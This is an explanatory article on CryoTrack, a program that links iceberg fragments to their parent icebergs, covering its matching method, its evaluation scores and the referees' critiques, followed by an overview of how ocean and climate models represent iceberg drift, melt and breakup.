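The score leaves out points that have no close partner on the other outline. This is essential for fragments, because part of a fragment's edge is the crack where it broke off. That part was inside the parent before the breakup, so nothing on the parent's outline matches it.

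Leaving points out also means the score does not measure how much of the edge matches. Open3D's *ICP registration*, a guide to another program for aligning sets of points, describes a separate measure for this called fitness, the share of points that have a match. CryoTrack chooses between parents by RMSE alone, so a child with 12 points that match one parent to within 20 metres would go to that parent, even if 80 of its points matched another parent to within 30 metres.

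### Fitting several children into one parent

An iceberg may break into many pieces, so the program has to fit several children inside the same parent with little overlap. It begins with the largest child and compares it with every candidate parent that is large enough and in the right area. It links the child to the parent with the lowest RMSE, then cuts the child's shape out of that parent. It returns the rest of the parent to the list of candidates and moves on to the next child.

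Suppose an iceberg of 100 square kilometres, P, breaks up between two images. Three children survive, with areas of 45, 25 and 12 square kilometres. The other 18 square kilometres have melted or broken into pieces too small to detect. Another iceberg, Q, which covered 60 square kilometres, has also disappeared from the same area. The fits in this table are invented:

| Child | Fit with what remains of P | Fit with Q | Result | Area of P left |
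|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km² | 98% inside, RMSE 40 m | 97% inside, RMSE 130 m | Linked to P | 55.9 km² |
| 25 km² | 97% inside, RMSE 55 m | No placement above 96% | Linked to P | 31.7 km² |
| 12 km² | 99% inside, RMSE 60 m | 97% inside, RMSE 90 m | Linked to P | 19.8 km² |

The largest child has 98% of its area, or 44.1 square kilometres, inside P. The program removes that area, which leaves 55.9 square kilometres for the other two. After it places all three children, 19.8 square kilometres remain. This is more than the 18 square kilometres of missing ice because small parts of the children lie outside P's outline.

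The program does not require the children's areas to add up to the parent's. Evans and colleagues expected that they rarely would, because of melting, small fragments and errors in the outlines. But the program cannot detect that the remaining 19.8 square kilometres no longer exist. It keeps them on the list as a candidate parent, so it could link P to an unrelated iceberg of 2 square kilometres that drifted in from elsewhere.

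Starting with the largest child makes sense because it can fit in fewer places and has a longer edge to match. Removing it also creates new edges for the others. In the example, the 12-square-kilometre child might come from the middle of P and have none of P's original edge, so the program would at first have nothing to match it with. Once the other two are in place, the gap between them has edges that follow the cracks, and the last child may fit into it.

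The same process can spread errors. If the first child is in the wrong place, the remaining gap has the wrong shape, and the next child may not fit or may fit in the wrong position. Melting has a similar effect because a child that has lost ice from its edges leaves too large a gap. The method is "greedy", meaning it takes the best available match for each child and never revises it, even if a different choice would have given a better overall result.

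The program stops when every child has a parent or no acceptable matches remain. A child with no match starts a new lineage, as if it had come directly from a glacier or from outside the study area.

Five settings control this stage:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 5,000 m | How far an iceberg may stray from the typical drift |
| Probability threshold | 0.05 | How likely a parent's position must be |
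| Proportional overlap | 0.96 | How much of a child must lie inside its parent |
| Time buffer | 6 time steps | How far back to look for a parent |
| Length of stretch | 10 points | How much edge to compare at once |

Evans and colleagues tested combinations of settings and found no point at which performance suddenly changed. Lowering the overlap let in looser matches and made the remaining gaps less reliable for smaller child icebergs. Longer stretches took more computing and worked less well for small icebergs, while shorter ones contained too little detail to compare. Raising or lowering the time buffer tended to increase the share of false links.

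### When an iceberg gets a new number

After searching for parents at every time step, the program turns the links into lineages. It numbers icebergs the same way Evans and colleagues did when they adapted the Canadian database. It counts a breakup only when two or more icebergs share a parent.

If P in the example is iceberg 1, its three children become icebergs 2, 3 and 4. Suppose iceberg 3 later loses a piece of 2 square kilometres, and the program fits the piece back into it. The records would then be:

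| Number | Iceberg | Parent | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, 100 km² | None | 1 |
| 2 | Largest child, 45 km² | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Second child, 25 km² | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Third child, 12 km² | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Main part of iceberg 3, 23 km² | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | Piece of iceberg 3, 2 km² | 3 | 1 |

Iceberg 5 has a new number even though it is almost the same as iceberg 3. The US National Ice Center would have kept the old name, as it did for A-23A when A-23I broke off. In CryoTrack, a giant iceberg that shed 20 detectable pieces one at a time would get 20 new numbers, and anyone tracing its full path would have to follow the largest child from each breakup to the next.

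Conversely, an iceberg can lose much of its area and keep its number, as the 2008 ice island would through a winter in which it lost half its area. An iceberg can also keep its number if it changes so much that Btrack loses it and the second stage then matches a single remnant to the iceberg's last outline. A breakup requires more than one child, so the remnant keeps the old number.

A parent can have any number of children, but each child has only one parent because a fragment breaks from a single iceberg. The program can therefore trace every iceberg back along one line of descent and attribute all of its ice to one source. If a fragment fits two parents, the program keeps the link with the lower RMSE and takes the fragment off the list. It does not record the other possibility or how close the choice was. Evans and colleagues told a referee that they plan to replace this with probabilistic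 matching, which would give a measure of confidence for each link.

The rule causes errors when two touching icebergs share one outline for so long that CryoTrack treats their separation as a breakup. The merged outline is larger than either iceberg, so neither can be its parent, and it will usually start a new lineage. CryoTrack will then trace both icebergs back to the merged outline as if it had been a single iceberg.

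## How well CryoTrack performs, and what the referees questioned in 2025

CryoTrack follows intact icebergs well but misses most of the links between fragments and their parents. Evans and colleagues measured this by comparing CryoTrack's links with those made by the Canadian analysts. No standard measures existed for objects that can split into more than two pieces, so the team borrowed three measures from cell tracking and devised others to suit icebergs.

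### Tracking accuracy

Tracking accuracy reflects how much work a person would need to do to correct a program's tracks. It comes from the Cell Tracking Challenge, a competition for programs that follow cells under a microscope. Matula, Maška and colleagues (2015), in *Cell Tracking Accuracy Measurement Based on Comparison of Acyclic Oriented Graphs*, treat a set of tracks as a diagram, with a dot for each sighting of a cell and a line for each link between sightings. Every difference between the program's diagram and the correct one carries a penalty, and errors that take longer to fix by hand cost more:

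| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Missing an object | 10 |
| Merging two objects into one | 5 |
| Missing a link | 1.5 |
| Detecting an object that isn't there | 1 |
| Making a false link | 1 |
| Confusing a division with ordinary movement | 1 |

Evans and colleagues calculated the score with a software package called traccuracy, which uses the same penalties, according to traccuracy's *CTC/AOGM Metrics*. The package compares the total penalty, *C*, with the cost of drawing the correct diagram from scratch, *C*₀:

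tracking accuracy = 1 − *C* / *C*₀

CryoTrack scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The published paper's abstract misprints this as "0.98 %", but the August 2025 manuscript by Evans and colleagues gives the figure without the percent sign.

The score is high partly because CryoTrack received the analysts' own outlines. It could not miss an iceberg or invent one, so it avoided the heaviest penalties. If the analysts drew 1,000 outlines and joined them with about 1,000 links, drawing all of this from scratch would carry a penalty of 11,500 points, including 10,000 for the outlines. A program that received the outlines and made no links would lose only 1,500 points and still score 0.87.

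On the same scale, a score of 0.98 means a loss of about 230 points. Measured against only the 1,500 points for links, the same loss would give a score of about 0.85. The software can calculate a separate score for links, but the team did not publish one.

Programs in the cell competition have to find the cells themselves, and they lose most of their points for errors in doing so. In one film that Matula and colleagues analysed, the best of four programs lost about 1,690 points, 1,415 of them for these errors. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that perfect outlines "artificially elevated" their own score, and they suggest using that score as a benchmark for later tests with outlines from an automatic detector.

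### Broken tracks and mixed-up tracks

The other two measures from cell tracking show what kind of mistakes CryoTrack makes. Both compare tracks, where a track is the path of one iceberg between breakups. Target effectiveness measures how much of each analyst track the best-matching CryoTrack track covers. Track purity measures how much of each CryoTrack track belongs to a single analyst track. Both are averages that give more weight to longer tracks and ignore objects seen only once, as traccuracy's *Track Overlap Metrics* explains.

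Suppose the analysts followed an iceberg through 11 images, which makes 10 links, and CryoTrack missed one link, producing two tracks of six and three links. Target effectiveness would be 0.6, because the longer track covers six of the ten links. Track purity would still be 1, because neither track includes any other iceberg. Purity would fall if CryoTrack joined the paths of two different icebergs.

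CryoTrack scored 0.72 for target effectiveness and 0.87 for track purity, which suggests that it is more likely to break an iceberg's track into pieces than to mix up two icebergs. The comparison slightly overstates its purity, though, because an outline that CryoTrack fails to link to anything forms no track, so the failure lowers target effectiveness but not purity.

### Following an iceberg for weeks or months

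Operators of ships and oil platforms need to know an iceberg's path over the past few days or weeks because it helps predict where the iceberg will go next. For this use, Evans and colleagues measured how reliably CryoTrack keeps an iceberg's identity over a given interval. Here precision is the share of CryoTrack's links that are correct, and recall is the share of the analysts' links that it finds.

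Over a single interval, precision was 0.97, recall was 0.90 and the F1 score was 0.93. For every 100 links the analysts made, CryoTrack found 90 and added about three false ones. With the penalties above, these error rates would give a tracking accuracy of about 0.98, so the two results are consistent.

The F1 score stays above 0.90 for up to five intervals and above 0.75 for up to 30, but the length of an interval is unclear. The paper equates five intervals with about two months and 30 with about a year, because the Canadian analysts aimed for an outline every two weeks. Elsewhere it calls the same intervals time steps, which average about three days.

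| Number of intervals | F1 score | Length at two weeks each | Length at three days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 0.90 | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 30 | Above 0.75 | 14 months | 3 months |

The shorter lengths are more likely to be right. When a referee asked whether the intervals corresponded to real time periods, Evans and colleagues replied that they were irregular time steps and that it made no sense to convert them, although the paper does convert them. The difference hardly matters for shipping, because two weeks of reliable tracking already covers the period the team had in mind. It matters more for research on where icebergs release their fresh water, since many drift for longer than three months.

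On either reading, the score falls more slowly than it would if errors occurred at random. With an independent 7% chance of error in each interval, it would drop to about 0.70 after five intervals and 0.11 after 30. CryoTrack therefore probably follows some icebergs correctly for long periods and repeatedly loses others. A map in the paper shows one small iceberg with a long, correct track missing a single link, and a very small one with a series of missed and false links. Long intervals also include only icebergs that survive that long, which are probably larger and easier to recognise.

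### Half of the icebergs, but 94% of the area

Research on fresh water also depends on knowing which iceberg the ice first came from, called its root. Judged at each iceberg's last sighting, CryoTrack traced only 51% of icebergs to the correct root (root precision), but 94% when measured by area (root area precision). The abstract includes the 94%, but the 51% appears only in the paper's table of results.

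The 51% of icebergs that CryoTrack traced correctly made up 94% of the area, so they were on average about 15 times as large as the others. Evans and colleagues grouped the icebergs into size classes, each covering a tenfold range of area. CryoTrack found the correct root for the vast majority of icebergs larger than 10 square kilometres. Its performance was moderate between 0.1 and 10 square kilometres, and worst for the smallest icebergs. Small icebergs have shorter edges with fewer distinctive features, and they usually have more neighbours of a similar size.

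A correct root does not prove that CryoTrack linked the ice to a glacier. A newly calved iceberg is its own root, so its root should count as correct as long as CryoTrack does not attach it to another iceberg.

The team expects CryoTrack to work well on named Antarctic icebergs because most of them are larger than any in the Canadian database. The paper gives the size of most named icebergs as around 10,000 square kilometres, which is too high, given that A-68A was the sixth largest on record at 5,719. The team's argument doesn't depend on that figure, since even the smallest icebergs that qualify for a name are well above 10 square kilometres. But the argument applies only to the large icebergs and gives little indication of how well CryoTrack will work on their small fragments.

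### Two-thirds of the parent-child links are missing

For links between a fragment and its parent, CryoTrack's precision was 0.39 (the paper's table of results gives 0.38), meaning that 39 of every 100 links it made were correct. Its recall was 0.35, meaning that it found 35 of every 100 links the analysts recorded. The F1 score was 0.37.

The scoring is slightly generous. Suppose the analysts recorded that an iceberg split into a large piece and a small one, but CryoTrack missed the small piece and treated the large one as the same iceberg. CryoTrack failed to detect the breakup, but its link to the large piece still counts as correct because it joins the right two outlines. Only the link to the small piece counts as missed.

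The paper illustrates the range of results with four breakups. CryoTrack linked every child correctly for one medium-sized parent and one small one. For a large parent, it linked three children correctly and missed a fourth. In the worst example, it linked one child correctly, missed four and added four that did not belong.

CryoTrack can miss most of the links and still trace 94% of the area correctly. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap between the two root scores to the mix of iceberg sizes and to better tracking of large icebergs. The rest of the explanation can be worked out from how the measures are defined.

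Suppose an iceberg breaks into one piece of 90 square kilometres and nine pieces of 0.5 square kilometres each. CryoTrack links the large piece and two of the small ones to the parent. It links two more small pieces to the large piece, as if they had broken off later, and finds no parent for the other five. The scores would be:

| Measure | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-child links found | 3 of 10 | 30% |
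| Icebergs traced to the correct root | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Area traced to the correct root | 92 of 94.5 km² | 97% |

The two pieces linked to the wrong parent still have the correct root because that parent belongs to the same family. The area score is high because almost all the ice is in the large piece. A large iceberg can also keep its correct root without a parent-child link if it loses so little ice that the first stage of CryoTrack continues its tracklet.

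The 94% is therefore good evidence that CryoTrack can show where most of the surviving ice came from, but not that its family trees are right. A researcher who used the trees to count breakups, or to estimate how many pieces a typical iceberg produces, would be relying on links that are mostly wrong.

### Why small pieces of large icebergs go astray

CryoTrack often fails when all the surviving children are much smaller than the parent, or when together they make up only a small part of its area. Each child then shares at most a short stretch of edge with the parent, and many may share none.

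The rule that 96% of a child iceberg must lie inside its parent is also a weak test for a small child, which fits almost anywhere in the parent. If a square parent is 10 kilometres across, a square child 8 kilometres across fits inside it without being rotated only if the child's centre lies in the middle 4% of the parent's area. For a child 1 kilometre across, the figure is 81%.

The wide spacing of points on a large parent's outline adds to the problem, and the spacing would be even wider in the Antarctic. If A-23A had been a square when it calved, its 256 points would have been about a kilometre apart. A stretch of ten points would have spanned 9 kilometres, more than twice the perimeter of a square fragment of 1 square kilometre, so any match between their edges would be a coincidence. CryoTrack could probably link such a fragment to A-23A only through a series of breakups that produced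 icebergs of intermediate size.

### Why new icebergs near a glacier get false parents

The other common failure occurs near the front of a glacier, where many small icebergs can calve at almost the same time. CryoTrack can choose only an existing iceberg as a parent, so it can assign false parents to icebergs that came from the glacier. The same can happen with icebergs that drift in from outside the study area.

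To see how much this mattered, Evans and colleagues removed every outline that touched Petermann Fjord and repeated the evaluation. They made one correction by hand, for an iceberg that had left the fjord, drifted back in and broken up there. Its children first appeared outside the fjord, so the team changed the iceberg's number to keep the family together. The results were:

| Measure | Whole study area | Outside the fjord |
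|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Target effectiveness | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Track purity | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Root precision | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Root area precision | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Parent-child links: precision | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Parent-child links: recall | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Parent-child links: F1 score | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Outside the fjord, 70% of the parent-child links that CryoTrack made were correct, but it still found only 34% of the links that the analysts recorded. For every 100 links in the analysts' record, false links fell from about 55 to about 15, while missed links stayed at about 65.

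The problems near the glacier therefore explain many of the false links but hardly any of the missed ones. The test can't show how many of the false links were due to the missing glacier front, because icebergs are most crowded in the fjord and removing it made the task easier in other ways too.

### The team's proposed fixes

The most direct remedy is to give CryoTrack the outline of the glacier's front before and after each calving. The program could then treat the front as a possible parent and match new icebergs to the part that had disappeared. Evans and colleagues could not try this because they had neither outlines of the front nor images from which to draw them. Judging by the fjord test, adding the outlines should reduce the number of false links but would probably do little to find missing links.

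The team also plans to make the matching probabilistic. The program currently accepts the best fit for each child iceberg in turn. The new version would compare the likelihood of every plausible match with the likelihood that the iceberg had calved from a glacier or drifted in from outside. It would also account for the possibility that a missing iceberg had drifted out of the area. The team expects this to help with small children too, although it cannot restore melted edge details.

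Adjusting the present settings is unlikely to solve both problems, because the changes the team tried tended to improve one score but lower another, or to make results worse. The team reports that a wider search for parents increased precision and reduced recall. A wider search usually does the opposite, as it did in the first stage, so the team may have swapped the two terms.

A supervised tracker such as Trackastra is another option if the original radar images become available. The team also intends to test CryoTrack on outlines from an automatic detector, then in the Antarctic, and eventually across the whole continent. It expects to have to retune the smoothing and the length of the stretches the program compares. The paper has no results for any of these changes.

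### What the referees asked

The journal, *The Cryosphere*, publishes referees' comments alongside the authors' replies. Two anonymous referees commented on the paper on 8 and 11 August 2025. Evans and colleagues replied on 19 August, and the journal accepted the revised version three days later.

Both referees considered the method promising but asked for a fuller account of its weaknesses. One pointed out that the scores for parent-child links "look pretty low" and that the paper gave examples of success without explaining the many failures. In response, the team added two examples with errors, including the one with four false links, and explained the two common failures.

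**Untested regions.** One referee noted that the team had tested CryoTrack only near Petermann Glacier and thought it might struggle with the many Greenland glaciers that calve small icebergs frequently. The team agreed that CryoTrack needed more tests and said so in the revised paper, explaining that no other database recorded lineages in the same way. The other referee suggested the 2025 survey of Antarctic breakups, which the team added as a possible resource for future tests.

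The team also argued that small icebergs from such glaciers rarely survive far beyond the fjord, so they affect distant parts of the ocean less. That is reasonable for Greenland but less reassuring for the Antarctic, where many small icebergs drift more than 500 kilometres from the nearest large one. The team openly acknowledged the gap in its reply but did not fill it, so the paper's scores still measure performance on only one stretch of coast.

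The lineages were drawn by hand, and the same referee asked whether relying on an analyst's judgement to choose each parent iceberg created "severe uncertainties". Evans and colleagues answered that human interpretation was the only practical way to produce such a large record, and they added a sentence acknowledging the uncertainty.

This justifies using the database, but it doesn't show how often the analysts were wrong. People also make mistakes when they track cells by hand, so Matula and colleagues reduced the problem by using reference tracks that combined three experts' work by majority vote. Asking a second analyst to repeat even a sample of the Canadian links would show how closely two people agree, and so how high a score CryoTrack could reasonably reach. The team could also have scored the links the analysts had marked as very certain separately from the doubtful ones.

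Both referees questioned the treatment of time. One wanted the graph of F1 scores to show hours or days, and the other called the uneven time steps a clear limitation. The team made the wording more explicit and left a better method for future work. That is a fair limit for one paper to set on the tracking itself, but it is not enough for the scores. Every outline has a date, so the team could have grouped the results by the number of days between sightings, which would have shown whether the program keeps an iceberg's identity for three months or a year.

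Both referees questioned the choice of 256 points for every iceberg. The team defended it at length but reported no comparison with other numbers of points or with equal spacing in metres. The team also listed the resulting uneven spacing as a cause of CryoTrack's failures.

**Small icebergs.** When a referee asked for the size of the smallest iceberg CryoTrack could reliably trace, the team gave the areas of its size classes but did not name a minimum. Based on the description, the safest minimum to assume is 10 square kilometres. The Antarctic size distribution implies that about 94% of icebergs are smaller than that, although they make up only about 3% of the total iceberg area at any one time.

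A referee also asked what would happen if two icebergs came so close together that they appeared as one. Evans and colleagues described how the program would respond, but considered this a detection error and therefore outside the study. That is reasonable for a test with hand-drawn outlines. The problem will matter much more once CryoTrack uses automatic ones, because detectors do merge neighbouring icebergs, as the British Antarctic Survey's own did near Thwaites Glacier.

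## Icebergs in ocean and climate models

An ocean model divides the sea into a grid and calculates how temperature, salinity and currents change in each cell. To include icebergs, its developers must specify how much ice calves, in what sizes, where it drifts, how fast it melts and when it breaks. Most models leave out breakup and nearly all large icebergs. Evans and colleagues expect that records of where fragments came from will improve how these models distribute fresh water.

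### Fresh water without icebergs

The simplest treatment leaves out icebergs and adds their fresh water directly to the sea, either along the coast or over a fixed area offshore. Some models spread it evenly south of 60°S, while others follow a map of where icebergs are thought to melt.

Adding the meltwater at the coast makes the sea there too fresh. A fixed map can be roughly right on average, but it does not change when calving or currents change. In *A comprehensive Earth system model (AWI-ESM2.1) with interactive icebergs*, Ackermann, Rackow and colleagues (2024) add that both methods usually leave out the heat that icebergs take from the sea as they melt.

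Marsh, Ivchenko and colleagues (2015), in *NEMO–ICB (v1.0)*, measured the effect of adding all of Antarctica's fresh water at the coast. They ran NEMO (Nucleus for European Modelling of the Ocean), a widely used ocean model, twice for the years 1976 to 2005, with the same total amount of fresh water. In the first run, all 2,210 billion tonnes a year from Antarctica entered the ocean at the coast. In the second, 1,140 billion tonnes of it left as icebergs.

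In the second run, the icebergs carried fresh water out to sea, so the surface around much of Antarctica was saltier by about 0.1 grams of salt per kilogram of water. Sea-ice cover fell by up to 20% in the eastern Weddell Sea and rose by up to 10% in the Bellingshausen Sea. The total mass of Antarctic sea ice fell by 2.9%.

By contrast, iceberg melt increased the volume of sea ice in the NEMO simulation by Merino and colleagues. Such results depend heavily on the run used for comparison. Marsh and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagreed in the same way, possibly because one comparison run spread the fresh water over the whole globe and the other added it at the coast. By 2015 most NEMO simulations of this kind already used fixed maps, so switching them to moving icebergs would probably change less than the coastal comparison suggests.

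### How NEMO's iceberg module works

The module represents icebergs as particles that drift across the grid. Each particle has a length, width and thickness and stands for a group of identical icebergs. Particles in the smaller size classes stand for more icebergs. Thickness ranges from 40 to 250 metres, and the largest icebergs are about a kilometre long. Calving rates vary along the coast but stay constant all year.

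The module calculates how each iceberg accelerates from the forces on it:

*M* d**v**/d*t* = **F**(rotation) + **F**(slope) + **F**(air) + **F**(water) + **F**(waves) + **F**(sea ice)

Here *M* is the iceberg's mass and **v** is its velocity. The first force comes from the Earth's rotation, which deflects moving ice to the left in the Southern Hemisphere. The second pushes the iceberg down the slope of the sea surface. The others are air drag, water drag, the push of the waves and drag from sea ice.

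Icebergs shrink as they drift. In the simulation by Marsh and colleagues, wave erosion caused 81.4% of the loss in the Southern Hemisphere, melting at the base 18.2%, and melting at the sides 0.4%.

England and colleagues use a similar set of formulas. In water free of sea ice, their waves reduce an iceberg's length *L* and its width at the rate

d*L*/d*t* = −(*a*₁√*w* + *a*₂*w*)

where *w* is the wind speed in metres per second, *a*₁ is 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ and *a*₂ is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. A wind of 10 metres per second removes about 2.9 metres a day, whatever the iceberg's size. At that rate, waves would destroy an iceberg 1 kilometre across in less than a year, but a square one of 300 square kilometres would last about 16 years.

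Their formula for the thickness *H* is

d*H*/d*t* = −*c* *u*^0.8 (*T* + 4) / *L*^0.2

Here *u* is the speed of the water past the iceberg, *T* is the water temperature in degrees Celsius, and *c* is 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. The 4 is there because the formula treats the ice as being at −4°C. If water at 1°C flows past a kilometre-long iceberg at 0.1 metres per second, its base loses about 12 centimetres of ice a day.

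In 2015, the standard version of the module used the temperature and current at the sea surface, although the base of an iceberg may be more than 200 metres down. When Marsh and colleagues used the temperature at the base instead, basal melting rose from 18.2% to 29.1% of the total in the Southern Ocean. The standard version also could not simulate icebergs running aground.

The simulated icebergs north of 66°S in the Southern Ocean held about 200 billion tonnes of ice, close to satellite estimates. The simulation was much less accurate in the North Atlantic, where 40 icebergs a year drifted south of 48°N, compared with an observed long-term average of about 400.

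The module's main weakness in the Antarctic is that its icebergs are too small. According to England and colleagues, icebergs larger than 3 square kilometres account for more than 95% of the ice that calves there, but the commonly used size classes do not include icebergs that large. The module instead divides this ice into small icebergs when it calves, keeping the total mass the same.

### Icebergs in the UK Earth System Model

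The UK Earth System Model (UKESM) combines NEMO with models of the atmosphere, land, vegetation and chemistry. Smith, Mathiot and colleagues connected UKESM to models of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets in *Coupling the U.K. Earth System Model to Dynamic Models* (2021). They describe this as the first time anyone had linked both ice sheets to an Earth system model of its generation.

This coupled version has interactive icebergs switched on. The ice-sheet models determine how much ice calves, and NEMO's module turns it into icebergs that release meltwater as they drift with the simulated currents. However, the fronts of the Antarctic ice shelves are fixed, so the model cannot simulate a shelf retreating because it calves faster. England and colleagues also list GO6, the British NEMO setup that the first UKESM uses, among the models with small icebergs.

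Ackermann and colleagues included UKESM in a 2024 table of climate models with interactive icebergs. They list it with the usual small iceberg sizes, but found no statement of whether its icebergs cool the sea as they melt. The versions in the table date from 2021 and 2022, so the version in use in late 2026 may have different settings.

### Breaking icebergs at the edges

If a model includes large icebergs but not their breakup, the icebergs last too long. One way to model breakup is the footloose mechanism, in which an underwater ledge bends the edge of an iceberg until a strip snaps off. Wagner, Wadhams and colleagues proposed it in *The "footloose" mechanism* after they saw such a ledge form around an ice island in Baffin Bay.

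England and colleagues turned the idea into a simple rule. Each day, the model breaks a random number of pieces off a large iceberg. The chance of exactly *k* pieces is

*P*(*k*) = *r*ᵏ e⁻ʳ / *k*!

where *r* is the average number per day. With *r* set to 4, there is a 2% chance that nothing breaks off on a given day. Each piece covers about 0.25 square kilometres, so the iceberg loses about 1 square kilometre a day. Breakup stops where sea ice covers more than half the water, or when the iceberg is less than about 900 metres long.

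The team tested the rule on 10,000 simulated icebergs of 300 square kilometres and compared them with a real one of similar size, B-17A. The simulated icebergs survived in open water for 25 to 30 years without breakup, but for one to three years with it. B-17A deteriorated over 15 months after it reached the open ocean.

England and colleagues then simulated icebergs from all around Antarctica in three ways, with the same total of about 1,300 billion tonnes of meltwater a year:

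| Icebergs included | Breakup | Where the meltwater went |
|---|---|---|
| Small only | No | 60% within 100 km of the coast |
| Up to 1,000 km² | No | Spread across the Southern Ocean, with 30% carried north of 40°S |
| Up to 1,000 km² | Yes | Concentrated from the Weddell Sea into the South Atlantic, and off East Antarctica |

The 60% amounts to about 780 billion tonnes a year close to the coast. The 30% is about 390 billion tonnes a year in waters where even the largest icebergs are rarely seen, since few travel north of 45°S.

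The third map is the most realistic, but it depends on *r*, which observations constrain only loosely. A higher value would bring the result closer to the first map, and a lower one closer to the second. The rule also uses the same rate in calm, cold water as in rough, warm water.

### A rate that depends on the sea

Alex Huth and two colleagues at Princeton University replaced the fixed breakup rate in *Parameterizing tabular-iceberg decay in an ocean model* (2022). Their model tracks the growth of the underwater ledge as waves erode the ice above it, and breaks off a piece when the ledge is long enough. Icebergs therefore break faster in rough or warm seas. For an iceberg 250 metres thick, the ledge must reach 33 to 93 metres, and the piece is 216 to 384 metres wide, depending on the stiffness and strength of the ice, neither of which is well known.

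The team ran an American ocean and sea-ice model with the scheme for 120 simulated years, using the first 60 to let the number of icebergs settle. Large icebergs drifted much too far north when the model left out breakup but followed realistic paths when it was included, as England and colleagues also found.

Fragment size affected the meltwater map more than breakup rate did. Two runs with fragments of the same size produced similar maps, even though their breakup rates differed by a factor of 2.5. Runs with fragments almost twice as long left more of the meltwater near the coast. Smaller fragments escape the coastal current more easily because the wind has more influence on them.

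The scheme can be fast enough for climate models if it groups fragments instead of tracking each one separately. Grouping cut the computing time from 24.6 minutes per simulated year to 2.7 minutes, which was about half the time needed for a run with only small icebergs.

### Breaking an iceberg in a current

The footloose mechanism removes narrow strips, so it cannot explain how an iceberg splits into large pieces. *Ocean currents break up a tabular iceberg* (Huth, Adcroft and colleagues, 2022) studied two such breaks in A-68A in December 2020. The first happened around 17 December, probably when the iceberg touched the seabed near South Georgia. Four days later, a long "finger" broke off in water too deep for the iceberg to touch the bottom.

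The team modelled the iceberg as particles with a radius of 1.5 kilometres, joined by bonds that snap when the ice is pulled too hard. Using many particles lets the model apply a different current to each end of the iceberg, which it could not do with a single particle. In the simulation, the finger entered a stronger eastward current than the rest of the iceberg and tore off around 20 December. Satellite images showed it partly separated on 21 December and completely detached the next day.

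The simulation shows that currents could have caused the break, but it is weaker evidence that they did. Huth and colleagues adjusted the strength of the ice and the drag of the water until the simulation matched what had happened, and they placed the shallow area by hand. They acknowledge that other settings might work as well and that theirs may not suit other icebergs.

The simulation covered one iceberg for two weeks, so it gives no estimate of how this kind of breakup would change the distribution of meltwater. It took about 10 seconds of computing per simulated day, or roughly an hour per simulated year for a single giant iceberg. The team considers that fast enough for century-long simulations.

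### What melting icebergs do to the deep ocean

Ackermann and colleagues ran a German Earth system model for 700 simulated years with Antarctic icebergs of up to 400 square kilometres. One run included both the icebergs' fresh water and their cooling effect, two each included only one of these, and a fourth had no icebergs.

The deep ocean cooled by up to 0.2°C in the run with both effects. It cooled similarly in the run with only the heat loss, and did not cool in the run with only the fresh water. The formation of Antarctic Bottom Water in the Indian and Pacific sectors increased by up to 10%, although this was within the model's normal variation.

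A rough calculation confirms the size of the overall cooling. The model's icebergs totalled 1,731 billion tonnes a year, and melting a kilogram of ice takes 334,000 joules, so melting them took about 5.8 × 10²⁰ joules from the ocean each year. Spread through all the world's seawater, that heat loss would cause a cooling of about 0.01°C per century, the same as the model's average over the first 400 years.

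The run without icebergs left out this heat loss. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that models should include the heat loss, and weaker evidence about how much the location of the meltwater matters. Marsh and colleagues ran NEMO with the heat option switched off. Ackermann and colleagues also had no breakup scheme, and the icebergs that left the coast drifted farther north than observations show.

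### What lineages could add

England and colleagues had to guess how many pieces break off a large iceberg each day. A series of outlines of the iceberg could alone provide part of the answer, because its shrinking area shows how much ice it is losing. But a loss of 14 square kilometres in two weeks could mean 56 pieces of 0.25 square kilometres or two pieces of 7 square kilometres. To tell which, researchers need to find the fragments and link them to the parent iceberg.

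Fragment size may be the most useful information that lineages could supply, because it strongly affected the meltwater in the Princeton runs. It is also CryoTrack's weakest area. Across the whole study area, its total number of parent-child links would be almost right, because false links offset most of the missed ones. Outside Petermann Fjord, it makes only about half as many links as the Canadian analysts recorded, so a breakup rate based on them would be about half the true rate.

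CryoTrack is better suited to measuring how far ice travels from its source and how long it takes. Because it traces most of the ice area to the correct root, its records could show how ice from one large calving spreads over the following months. A modeller could release the same icebergs in a simulation and check whether the ice ends up in the same places. Evans and colleagues also suggest using the links to study how faster flow or more calving at one glacier would affect distant parts of the ocean. The delay before melting is harder to measure because a lineage ends when the pieces become too small to detect, which may be well before they melt.

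Researchers could also use lineages to test the assumptions in breakup schemes. The footloose rule allows no breakup in dense sea ice, yet the 2025 survey of the Antarctic coast found hundreds of breakups in sea ice. Many of them must have had another cause, such as collisions, which England and colleagues did not simulate.

### What outlines leave out

Ocean and climate models need an iceberg's volume, which cannot be calculated from its outline alone. A-68A thinned so much as it drifted that multiplying its later area by its original thickness would have overestimated the remaining ice by 40%.

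Satellite altimeters can measure iceberg thickness, but they cover only narrow strips and miss many small icebergs. Knowing which iceberg a fragment broke from would help, because a fragment starts out about as thick as the part of the parent it came from. Researchers could use the parent's measured thickness as the starting value for all its fragments, then estimate how much each had melted since.

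Outlines do not give the melt rate either. When an iceberg's area shrinks, the ice may have melted at the edges or broken into pieces too small to see, and melting from below does not change the area. Estimating the melt rate requires repeated thickness measurements, or a model supplied with the water temperature and current.

Iceberg outlines also don't show what caused a fracture. The two breaks in A-68A would look much alike in outline, with a large piece coming off each time. Huth and colleagues could tell them apart only because they also had maps of the seabed and the currents. A breakup rule based on outlines alone might work for today's ocean but fail if the waves, currents or sea ice changed.

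### How much breakup matters for forecasts

Breakup has little effect on how much fresh water Antarctica adds to the ocean, because icebergs eventually melt whether or not they break up. That total depends on the ice sheet, and models differ widely on how much of it comes from icebergs. Ackermann and colleagues used a calving rate 591 billion tonnes a year higher than the one Marsh and colleagues used, a difference of more than 50%. No iceberg tracker can predict how the calving rate will change over the next century.

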